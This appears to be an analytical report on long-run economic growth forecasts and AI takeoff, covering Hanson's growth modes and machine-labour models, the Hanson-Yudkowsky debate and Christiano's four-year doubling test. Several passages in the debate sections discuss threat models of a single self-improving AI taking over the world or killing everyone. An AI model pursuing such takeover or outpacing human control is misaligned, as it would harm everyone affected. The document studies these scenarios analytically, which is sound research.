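Hanson's wording grew more cautious as his estimate became more extreme. In March 2000 he wrote that we "should expect" the transition. In another message in April he called it likely, but also a "fantastic and radical prediction". In the December abstract, he moved from weeks to days and wrote that the historical pattern only "weakly" suggests that a new mode "might" appear.

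The data changed too. The March draft still used Deevey's population figures. Its CES table, which Finney quoted, had four modes, the slowest with a doubling time of 1.37 million years and the next with one of 130,000, a speed-up of only about tenfold. If the next transition had resembled that one, the new doubling time would have been about seven months. When Hanson replaced Deevey's figures, the small speed-up disappeared from the table. Brain growth became the earliest mode, and the speed-up from brain growth to hunting happened to be about 150-fold. Without that substitution, the three speed-ups in May would not have agreed so closely, and the forecast would have been less precise.

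### Tests on data the models had not seen

Hanson checked the models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. Output in De Long's series rose 37-fold, and the sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold rise. The CES model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed, from 6.4 years to 6.3. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

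The actual figure of 37 partly reflects De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods. If that adjustment accrued evenly over two centuries, it accounts for a factor of two.

The years since 2000 provide another test. With the May 2000 parameters, the CES model implies that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the sum of exponentials implies about 2.4-fold. Output doubled by Roodman's figures. Adjusting for new goods at De Long's average pace raises that to nearly 2.3-fold, which is close to the sum of exponentials and well below the CES model. The CES model, which produced the forecast of a doubling time of weeks, has now done worse than the sum of exponentials on both tests.

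Neither test bears directly on the forecast, though, because industrial growth was well under way by 1900, whereas the forecast concerns a mode that has not yet started. Suppose someone before the industrial era had extrapolated from Hanson's figures for hunting and farming alone. Farming was about 250 times faster than hunting, so they would have expected the next mode to double every 3.7 years. That is within a factor of two of the CES estimate for industry, though about four times faster than any growth the world has seen. Hunting had lasted 8.9 doublings, so they would have expected farming to last until about the year 3200, which is more than a thousand years too late.

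### What a handful of modes can support

The three human growth modes give two speed-ups, and adding brain size gives a third. If, as Hanson assumes, each speed-up is an independent draw from one distribution, the next has only an even chance of falling within the range of the previous three, whatever the distribution looks like. With only two previous speed-ups, the chance would be one in three. So if the CES model is also correct, the next doubling time is as likely to fall outside the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks as inside it.

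There is also little reason to grant the assumption. Brain size is not output, as Hanson acknowledged, and the evolution of larger brains has little in common with farmers clearing land. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky saw no strong reason why the timing or speed of growth modes should follow any pattern, but still thought Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. His view seems about right for the broad claim that a much faster mode is possible, but it doesn't support a figure in weeks.

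A theory of why growth modes change could make up for the small number of past cases. Hanson suggested that a mode might need a minimum scale, so that industry was impossible until the economy reached a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, people in a larger economy might make more attempts to find a new mode. Both ideas explain why the faster modes came later, but neither predicts how far off the next threshold is or explains why crossing it should multiply growth by a hundred rather than by two.

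Roodman knew of no simple equation whose solutions produce growth in jumps. His technical paper does show that a plain sum of exponentials follows from a simple linear system, but that system has the odd implication that every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, too small to notice. This can't be literally true. Extrapolated back from 1903 to 1400, the industrial term, which doubles every 15 years, shrinks to less than $100 of output a year for the whole world, about a quarter of what keeps one person alive. A few centuries earlier, it is a fraction of a cent. Industry must have started at some point, and the model doesn't explain how.

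Roodman also objects that Hanson stopped after one step. If new modes keep arriving at the same ratios, a mode that doubles output every two weeks ends after about eight doublings, or 16 weeks. The next mode is 150 times faster, so it doubles output about every two hours and ends within a day. The one after that lasts a few minutes. All the later modes together add less than a day to the 16 weeks, and output is infinite by the end. A model made entirely of exponentials therefore produces the same impossible result as the hyperbolic equation.

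Over the very long run, Hanson's sequence roughly follows a hyperbola, except that the growth rate rises in steps. In the CES table, output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. For farming, the figures are 7.6 and 7.2. Dividing the second number by the first in each pair gives the average scale exponent B over each step, which is 0.89 for hunting and 0.95 for farming. Both are not far from the value of 1 in Kremer's simple model.

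Hanson expected the series of growth modes to end. Even a "slow" new mode that doubled every two years would go through twenty doublings in forty years, more than any earlier mode, and he expected growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most. He has since kept to his forecast of a new mode. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later blog post, he expected a change within a century or so, completed in under five years, to an economy that doubles at least every month. He conceded that the data on animals, foragers and early farmers are poor, and proposed a way to test the model against the past. If he is right, the capacities of foragers grew at a fairly smooth rate throughout their era, apart from temporary disasters.

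Whether history moved in steps or along a curve also affects how much warning people would have. On a hyperbola, growth rises visibly for decades before it becomes extreme. In Hanson's illustration of a step, growth in 2040 is almost exactly the same as in 2039, but by 2047 the economy has grown more than in all of earlier human history.

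## Machines in place of workers in Hanson's two 1998 growth models

Hanson's growth modes describe jumps in growth but don't explain their causes. He looked for a cause in two other papers from 1998. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, from June, he argued that no single technology was likely to bring very fast growth soon, though all new technologies together might do so by about 2150. But by September he had built a model in which one technology, machines that can do human work, makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

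### Supply and demand for capital

In the June paper, growth depends on investment. Capital means anything that helps make what people want, including skills. Some capital makes products and some makes more capital. The economy grows faster when people devote more capital to making capital, or when that capital multiplies faster.

Technology determines which investments are possible. Picture them lined up from the most to the least profitable. Investors work down the line until the next project would pay less than they require, and the last project they fund sets the market rate of return. What they require depends on human nature:

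r = p + g

Here r is the market rate of return, p is the rate at which people discount the future, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Growth matters because people who expect to be richer later will get less from an extra dollar then. Hanson put p at about 3 percent a year on evolutionary grounds. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources a generation from now half as much as resources today. A value that halves every 23 years falls by about 3 percent a year.

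Two more equations complete the model. An investor receives only a fraction i of a project's total return R, because other people gain too, for example by copying an invention. So r = i·R. Total growth is g plus population growth, n, and it equals R times s, the share of capital that goes into making more capital. Together, the three equations give

r = (p − n) / (1 − s/i)

and total growth is s/i times r.

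When s/i is well below 1, better technology mainly raises saving and hardly changes the return. As s/i approaches 1, investors have little capital left to offer and the return climbs steeply. Hanson called these a slow mode, in which human impatience sets the rate of return, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits investment. He estimated where the economy had been at four dates.

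| Year | Growth per person (g) | Population growth (n) | Rate of return (r) | Savings fraction (s/i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 13% |
| 1825 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 1905 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 50% |
| 1995 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 68% |

The savings fraction rose fivefold while the return rose by only two-thirds. With the 1995 values of p and n, total growth would be 14 percent a year at a savings fraction of 90 percent and 30 percent a year at a savings fraction of 95 percent.

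Hanson got his date of 2150 by extending the last column in a straight line. Since 1825 the fraction had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would go from 68 to nearly 100 percent in about 150 years. The line uses four points, and the earliest is based on two countries and a growth estimate he called very crude.

The trend also depends on population, because faster population growth raises the savings fraction s/i, which equals (g + n)/(p + g) in Hanson's equations. If population growth had stayed at 0.4 percent, the 1995 figure would have been 48 percent instead of 68. World population growth has since slowed to 0.83 percent a year. If consumption per person still grows by 2 percent, the savings fraction is now about 57 percent, which puts the economy further from the fast mode than when Hanson wrote.

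### Why one good technology is not enough

Hanson derived three conditions for very fast growth. First, investments must on balance benefit people other than the investor, which means that i is below 1. Otherwise s/i could not get close to 1, because people cannot save more than everything they have. Second, saving must settle close to i. Third, the return on the worst project that anyone funds must become very large. In the equations, meeting the third condition also moves saving towards i, so the first and third conditions are the real hurdles.

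Hanson argued that the worst project matters so much because competition uses up the extra profit from better ones. Few investors own a long-term right to a project. Microsoft had a lucrative position in operating systems by 1998, but it had first had to win an open race against rivals. In such races, teams start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, even if the project would be worth far more to a team that could safely wait. If investors see a technology coming, it can therefore make a moderate number of projects much better and leave growth unchanged.

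A technology raises growth only if it improves the marginal project, which requires it to have uses almost everywhere. Production needs land, energy, raw materials, many kinds of specialised labour, legal services and regulatory approval. An input that keeps improving more slowly than the others becomes "a bottleneck" that holds back growth in everything made with it. Hanson faced this problem, which later critics would make central. Free electricity generation would make little difference at first, because consumers pay mostly for transporting electricity. Computers were quickly getting cheaper, but the cost of training people who understood both computers and the business that needed them was not falling as quickly.

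So a technology that triggered the fast mode would have to improve nearly every form of capital, and Hanson thought that no technology so far had done this. He asked anyone who expected such a technology to explain in standard economic terms why it would meet his conditions.

### Labour that can be manufactured

His own model of machine intelligence comes close to such an explanation. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced it to the extropians list on 30 September, and he later revised the paper and changed one word of the title. The figures below come from the revised version, in which Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, writes world output as

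Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent gives the effect of one input. With α at 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. The important step is the definition of labour:

L = H + U

H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace human workers. People can increase U by spending output on more machines, just as they can build more factories. Human labour grows only as fast as the population, however rich the economy becomes.

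At first, a machine that could do a person's job costs more than it would earn, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers keep getting cheaper and make workers more productive, and wages rise with output per person. When a machine worker becomes as cheap as a human one, investors start building them, and the supply of labour can then grow as fast as the demand for it. Falling computer prices now lower wages, unless people will pay extra for human service. This shift doesn't require a breakthrough on any particular date, since machine workers could be possible long before they are affordable.

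In the steady state without machine workers, output grows at the rate

(g_A + α·n + γ·c) / (1 − β − γ)

where g_A is the growth rate of general technology, n is population growth and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed 1 percent growth in technology, 1.5 percent growth in population, and computer prices that halve every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. The top of the fraction is then 2.07 percent and the bottom is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3 percent a year.

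Once machines do the work, labour behaves like computers. Its exponent moves from n, which is small, to c, which is large, and the growth rate becomes

(g_A + (α + γ)·c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

The numerator is now 10.4 percent and the denominator is 0.23, so growth is 45 percent a year. This rate is instantaneous, so with compounding the economy is 57 percent larger after a year.

| Case | Growth rate | Doubling time |
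|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines do all jobs | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep some jobs (human labour's exponent falls to 0.05) | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines do all jobs, exponents 20 percent higher | about 150% | under 6 months |

### How much depends on computer prices

Most of the jump comes from the assumed fall in computer prices. The numerator of the fraction rises fivefold and the denominator halves. If computer prices did not fall, the same formulas would give growth of 2.9 percent before machine workers and 4.3 percent after. If prices halved every ten years, growth would rise from about 3 percent to 12 percent. Being able to manufacture workers raises growth by itself, because output can then buy every major input, but with Hanson's exponents, the tenfold increase requires the cost of machine workers to keep halving every two years.

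Hanson considered his estimate conservative, mainly because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. When a list member, Doug Bailey, suggested letting technology respond to growth, Hanson answered that he had kept it separate "to avoid the accusation that I cooked my big growth speedup implications". He also made the exponents sum to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent, which rules out superexponential growth.

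The revised paper includes the variant that Bailey wanted. In it, technology improves with the total amount the world has produced so far, and computers get cheaper with the total number built. Hanson tuned this version to give the familiar 16-year doubling time, then shifted a little of labour's role to machines. Lowering human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time to 13 months, while the same change in the basic model cut it only to 14 years. At 0.24, steady growth was no longer possible and the growth rate kept rising. The model is too sensitive to be used to estimate how much automation would set off an acceleration, but it does reproduce Kremer's loop, with machines in place of births.

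Other assumptions are less cautious. New capital is ready the moment someone pays for it, and nothing wears out. That matters little when the economy doubles every 16 years, but a chip factory takes longer than 18 months to build. Investors also supply whatever capital the growth path needs. With the preferences Hanson gave them in the June paper, the share of output they must invest, including spending on education, rises from about 39 percent to about 75 percent. Fast growth in the June paper also requires people to save nearly as much as they can be induced to.

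In the basic model, machines become competitive in every job at once, so Hanson also tried a version in which they take over jobs one at a time. Each job makes the others more valuable, and people keep the work in which their advantage over computers is greatest. Growth still ends up far higher, and the changeover can be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year.

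Hanson saw some support for the machine model's 18-month doubling time in his growth-mode forecast, which then predicted that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. He had linked the two ideas by suggesting, in *Robin Hanson's Working Papers with Abstracts*, that computer hardware might drive the next growth mode. But by May 2000 his preferred growth-mode model put the next doubling time at about two weeks, roughly forty times shorter than in the machine model. The economy had not made such a jump by the end of 2025.

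### What later authors took up and what they had to answer

Later reports also model labour that can be manufactured. Davidson writes total labour as human labour plus AI labour, the same equation Hanson uses, and lists Hanson's paper among the few he studied most closely. In Davidson's terms, machine workers make labour an accumulable input again, as it was when higher output led to more births. Unlike Hanson's basic model, the models Davidson mainly relies on have technology respond to output too, so growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a higher rate.

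Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, credit Hanson with the point that rising wages will eventually make machine workers profitable if they can be built at any price. They also follow his treatment of inputs in fixed supply, such as land. In a simplified version of his model, they show that growth would never settle at a steady rate if land were left out. With land's share of output at 5 percent, full automation still raises the steady growth rate more than tenfold.

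This treatment of land is the main point on which Hanson's two papers disagree. In the June paper, Hanson warned that a lagging input can limit economy-wide growth. In the machine-intelligence model, a lagging input slows growth but never stops it, because the production function fixes the elasticity of substitution between inputs at 1. However scarce land becomes, enough extra machinery can make up for it. If the elasticity were below 1, the scarcest input would eventually limit output, and even unlimited machine labour would not help much. In concluding that machines could bring very fast growth, Hanson therefore assumes away the strongest form of his earlier objection.

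The case that machine intelligence meets the June paper's test is stronger than the case for electricity or ordinary computers, since nearly every kind of production uses labour. Hanson later wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum, that machines with human-level intelligence "would do nicely" as the tool behind a revolutionary speed-up. Davidson had to address whether cheap labour would be enough for such a speed-up if energy, materials or permits lagged behind, and Aghion, Jones and Jones put that question at the centre of their work on AI and growth.

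Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who would debate Hanson at length ten years later, replied to the September announcement within a day with a different complaint. He called the outcome in Hanson's model a "Weak Singularity" and said he did not think it probable. If it did happen, he expected the upheaval to end in wars that would kill a significant fraction of humanity.

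## One project or the whole economy in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Hanson applied his growth modes to the debate about AI risk. Some people feared that a single AI, built in someone's basement, could improve itself quickly enough to take over the world within weeks. Hanson replied that past jumps in growth had spread through whole economies, so the next one probably would too, even if it was extremely fast. Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were poor guides to a machine that could redesign its own mind, and he expected one project to pull far ahead. They wrote some fifty blog posts on the question, mostly late that year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected them as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), in which "foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

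### Why Hanson expected the next jump to spread

Hanson's June 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum begins by explaining how complicated things improve. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement to one of them makes the tractor only slightly better. Most small gains come from the many people who build and use a thing rather than from research laboratories. Systems with more parts should therefore improve more smoothly, and the world economy has the most parts. In Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003, Hanson could find no acceleration due to any particular technology.

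This explains why jumps are rare but not why any happened. Hanson argued, as he had in 1998, that a jump needs an innovation that affects nearly everything. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10 percent of the American economy. Wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace workers would matter far more.

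He thought the most likely route to such a machine was whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it as software. He now pictured the job-by-job takeover from his 1998 model as a sea rising over a landscape. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at most tasks, so those tasks would form a plateau. A small further fall in the price of machines would flood it, even if machines never became smarter than people.

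Hanson forecast that the economy would then double every week to month, based on past speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold. But dividing the current 15-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Using the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier model gives roughly his range. Hanson noted that the magazine had made his opening bolder. His last draft said only that the coming change "may" be as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

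In *Outside View of Singularity*, published the same month, Hanson (2008) discussed who would benefit. An "inside view" forecast is based on imagining how a particular case will unfold, while an "outside view" forecast is based on the statistics of similar past cases. Psychologists have found that the outside view is often more accurate for ordinary projects. For his similar cases, Hanson used the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and he thought early adopters had gained less of an advantage each time. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe.

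He suggested three reasons. First, fewer generations now fit into each doubling of the economy, so the first movers have less time to outbreed everyone else. At 25 years per generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations in the hunting mode and 36 in the farming mode, and it now takes less than one. Second, people have become better at sharing information, so an idea can spread without its inventors displacing anyone. Third, larger regions now depend on one another, which makes it harder for a small group to push others aside.

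AI could reverse the trend in generations per doubling, and Hanson acknowledged that this reason was sensitive to changes in generation times. If copying a machine mind takes minutes, thousands of generations fit into a two-week doubling. His other two reasons assume that AI developers will trade and share as industrialists did. A commenter on the post doubted this, because rivals can take apart a machine they have bought, whereas a developer can keep an AI's code on its own servers.

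### A company that improves its own tools

In November, Hanson asked his readers to imagine UberTool, a company whose tools are good for making better tools. It would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were so low that it could take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few people had understood the potential of computers so early or in such detail. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements as well as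 a few key insights, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed factors that determine how far ahead the best competitor gets. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices or when early wins make later ones easier. They are smaller when information leaks or competitors need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity, together with the way early wins accumulate, helped explain why human brains had taken over the world but Engelbart had not.

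Engelbart's failure shows that a head start in ideas is not enough. It is weaker evidence about AI, because his tools could help researchers work together but could not improve their brains.

### Reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) set out his side more systematically. The central question is how much further improvement an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He compared this with a nuclear pile, in which each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron, is below 1, and grows if k is above 1.

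How quickly the neutrons arrive matters too. The first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Output grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled output every tenth of a second. In the same way, an AI that could improve by rewriting its own code would grow much faster than one that had to wait for new chip factories.

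Yudkowsky described three possibilities. If each gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power than the last, self-improvement fizzles out. If returns are just high enough to sustain growth, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, with each system contributing only a small part, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. If returns are high and arrive quickly, one system can improve faster than everyone else combined.

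Yudkowsky used Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every 18 months, to show what happens when the product of research also does the research. If researchers ran on computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, then four and a half, and computing power would be infinite after 36 months. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1, the same as in Kremer's simple model, but with faster thinkers in place of more people. Yudkowsky meant that a trend produced by human engineers should speed up if the engineers do, and he did not take the date literally.

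Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's model of machine intelligence counted only extra workers of human ability. He thought faster, larger or better-designed minds would be much more valuable, since no number of chimpanzees could match a human scientist. Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible.

### Evidence from the growth of the brain

Yudkowsky looked at human evolution for evidence on returns to thinking. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, evolution should have slowed as brains got better. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*.

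Yudkowsky also made a subtler argument from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less tissue, and thinking better brought little extra benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that saves energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concluded that better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

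The obvious objection is that selection for intelligence may have intensified as early humans came to compete more by their wits, so the effort behind each improvement could have risen steeply even if the improvements took similar lengths of time. Yudkowsky accepted that selection had probably intensified but still saw little room for sharply diminishing returns. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With a 3 percent advantage in a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 768 generations. If later mutations had brought much smaller benefits, most would have disappeared and evolution would have stalled.

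Yudkowsky argued that natural selection had applied fairly steady pressure from outside, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would get better at doing so as it improved. He therefore expected such a system either to get stuck early or to start growing rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that steeply diminishing returns between apes and humans are unlikely. It is weak evidence about returns above the human level or how long each improvement would take. Yudkowsky conceded that the fourfold increase is very little evidence of the size of the returns. Evolution also may not have been selecting for the abilities that make humans so powerful today, an objection that became important in 2018.

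### Which past events count

Yudkowsky complained more generally that anyone can choose a different set of past events and call the result the outside view. He called this "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010). Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with farming and industry, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law. A commenter on the forum LessWrong grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had come true 0 percent of the time.

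Yudkowsky preferred to ask what caused the past trends and whether those causes would persist. He drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who had argued that a statistical pattern can break down when the underlying conditions change. In the 1970s, for example, the established trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted once people came to expect inflation. Yudkowsky argued that AI would similarly change a condition common to every past growth mode, since all of them involved human brains of much the same design.

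Hanson replied that inventing new theories about the distant future is far too easy. He wanted people to test them first on familiar cases, where data could expose the bad ones. He also thought it unfair to reduce his position to one extrapolation, since he had spent much more time on the details.

Lucas's argument is a good reason to distrust a precise doubling time, but it does not show that growth will be faster than the extrapolation or that one project will win. Hanson's past transitions are also of little help in judging whether one project will win. In his own account, the earlier transitions gave the winners much larger advantages than the later ones. Yudkowsky thought AI resembled the arrival of human brains, while Hanson relied on a trend through four cases, two of which he called speculative.

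### Fast change and a large lead

Hanson expected extremely fast growth without a dominant project, so he and Yudkowsky did not mainly disagree about the speed of change. Speed still bears on whether one project dominates, because faster growth can make the same lead in calendar time more valuable. If output doubles every 15 years, a six-month lead amounts to about 2 percent growth. If abilities double every two weeks, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, a factor of about 8,000.

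Hanson assumed that a first mover's lead would last for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. A lead of a tenth of a doubling time puts the first mover only 7 percent ahead, however fast everyone is growing. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether followers can copy faster when leaders improve faster.

Yudkowsky noted that China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by 3 percent, partly because China could cheaply adopt knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees, however, could not catch up with early humans, because the genes behind better brains did not cross between species. He thought AI projects were more like separate species, because their designs were incompatible and they kept their results secret. But open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing ideas, and this helped persuade him that a world of many cooperating AIs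 was "not completely unthinkable".

### From growth modes to Christiano

The research group AI Impacts investigated both long-run growth and sudden jumps in technology. In *Historical economic growth trends*, it used De Long's series without his adjustment for new goods and fitted a smooth acceleration rather than Hanson's steps. Each time the economy doubled in size, the amount it added each year rose by a factor of 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which corresponds to a scale exponent between 0.5 and 0.75. The group noted that growth had since fallen far behind this trend but left open whether machines that replace human labour could change that.

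AI Impacts measured sudden jumps by how many years of progress at the earlier rate a single advance represented. If a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) considered jumps of more than ten years rare and found no convincing reason to expect one from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. For instance, the ability to copy an AI many times as soon as it works is not a convincing reason, because all software can be copied this way and a new program usually replaces one that is only slightly worse. AI Impacts also argued that feedback loops are common but rarely become powerful enough to dominate the world.

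The fuller results are less reassuring than the word "rare" suggests. By 2020, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) had examined 38 trends and found that 12 contained at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so a third is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. Only about 1.4 percent of new data points were jumps of this kind. Some jumps appeared only on narrow measures. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight, but no clear jump in energy per dollar.

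Grace (2018) introduced AI Impacts' review in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, posted on the group's blog on 24 February 2018, the day after the review was published. She added that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, "had basically the same idea at the same time". Christiano wrote in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) later applied the same fourfold rule to past output. The industrial revolution fit the rule. The only apparent exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BCE and, less certainly, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, when the data are sparse.

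In the comments on his post, Christiano called Hanson a central example of someone who expected a slow takeoff. He shared Hanson's view that AI would transform the economy broadly before any one system became overwhelmingly powerful. But he wrote about increasingly capable AI systems in general, and his argument did not depend on brain emulation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain emulation, which made Hanson's version less relevant.

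Christiano disagreed with many of Hanson's claims that real systems are messy and have many parts. He considered them irrelevant to the conclusion that change would be gradual, and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument. In his view, gradual change required only that many researchers were already trying to make AI as useful as possible, so that any very powerful system would follow one that was nearly as good.

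## Continuous takeoff in Christiano's 2018 argument

In *Takeoff speeds*, a blog essay from February 2018, Christiano argued that the first AI able to overwhelm the world would follow weaker AI that had already transformed it, and that the change would be visible in world output. Growth would pass through intermediate rates such as 50 percent on its way from 3 percent a year to 100 percent or more, and the rise from 50 to 100 percent would probably take years.

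### What "slow" means

Christiano called this "slow takeoff" and defined it as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. This report calls that definition the four-year doubling test. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. An economy that doubles in four years grows by an average of 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any recorded growth in world output.

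Others define takeoff by what AI can do. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called a takeoff slow if it took decades to centuries, moderate if it took months to years, and fast if it took minutes to days. A transition lasting a few years would be slow by Christiano's definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

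Christiano also stressed that a slow takeoff means more change sooner. For any given arrival date of superintelligent AI, a fast takeoff leaves the world fairly ordinary until just before that date, whereas a slow one puts it in upheaval for years beforehand. Yudkowsky (2021) called this framing disingenuous because the date is not fixed, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later than people who expect a fast one do. He is right about the timing, but Christiano's point about preparation depends only on whether weaker systems change the world before people build the most powerful ones.

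Christiano's picture of a fast takeoff, in which growth jumps from 3 percent to 3,000 percent, did not match Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky expected growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Whether output is the right measure is a separate dispute.

### A slightly worse AI, slightly earlier

Christiano's argument has two stated premises:

- Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
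- The slightly worse AI would transform the world nearly as much, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

If each AI system follows one that was nearly as good and had nearly as much effect, growth has to pass through intermediate rates before reaching the highest ones.

Christiano's conclusion depends on how long each stage lasts, which his premises don't specify. Yudkowsky pointed out that an almost-critical nuclear pile did exist before the first critical one, but only an hour before. He complained that by "before" Christiano implicitly meant five years before, not five days.

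A continuous path can pass or fail the test, depending on how fast AI's contribution to growth increases. Suppose the economy grows by 3 percent a year without AI, AI adds to that, and total growth reaches 100 percent in some year. If AI's contribution has doubled every year, growth in the four preceding years was about 9, 15, 27 and 52 percent. Output rose 2.4-fold over those years, so this path passes. If AI's contribution has instead grown fivefold every year, growth in the same four years was about 3, 4, 7 and 22 percent. Output rose by only 40 percent, so this path fails, even though it is also continuous and has a slightly worse AI before every better one.

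One of Christiano's two reasons for expecting the slower path was profit. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, because investors would have made enormous profits in those six months. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming there is no threshold below which an AI earns little and above which it improves itself rapidly.

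The other reason, which Christiano explained in a conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, was the pace of AI progress at the time. He expected AI's usefulness in each field to rise gradually until it matched that of people. At that point, he thought, AI would take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact. He saw no reason why AI should overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, instead of when it was about as fast as they were.

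In the calculation above, output passes the test if AI's impact doubles in about a year but fails if it doubles every five months. A moderate error in the estimated doubling time would therefore reverse Christiano's conclusion.

Self-improvement makes the rate harder to estimate. Christiano argued in the essay that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not behave that way, since a nuclear pile acts completely differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 others instead of 0.999. Christiano expected a loop that speeds up in stages. At some point AI would double the speed of the whole field of AI research, and it might double the speed again six months later and again three months after that. The interval halves each time, as in hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1.

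### The test on a smooth curve

Christiano thought the usual arguments for a fast takeoff were all consistent with "continuously accelerating hyperbolic growth". Only a few steps connect that curve to his test.

The four-year interval has to finish before the one-year interval begins. Any economy that doubles within one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment, so a test that let the intervals overlap would be nearly impossible to fail.

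Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so the doubling just before a one-year doubling takes 2^B years. That is two years if B is 1, four if B is 2, and eight if B is 3. Christiano's test for slow takeoff requires output to double within four years before the one-year doubling starts. Hyperbolic growth therefore passes the test if B is at most 2 and fails if B is 3.

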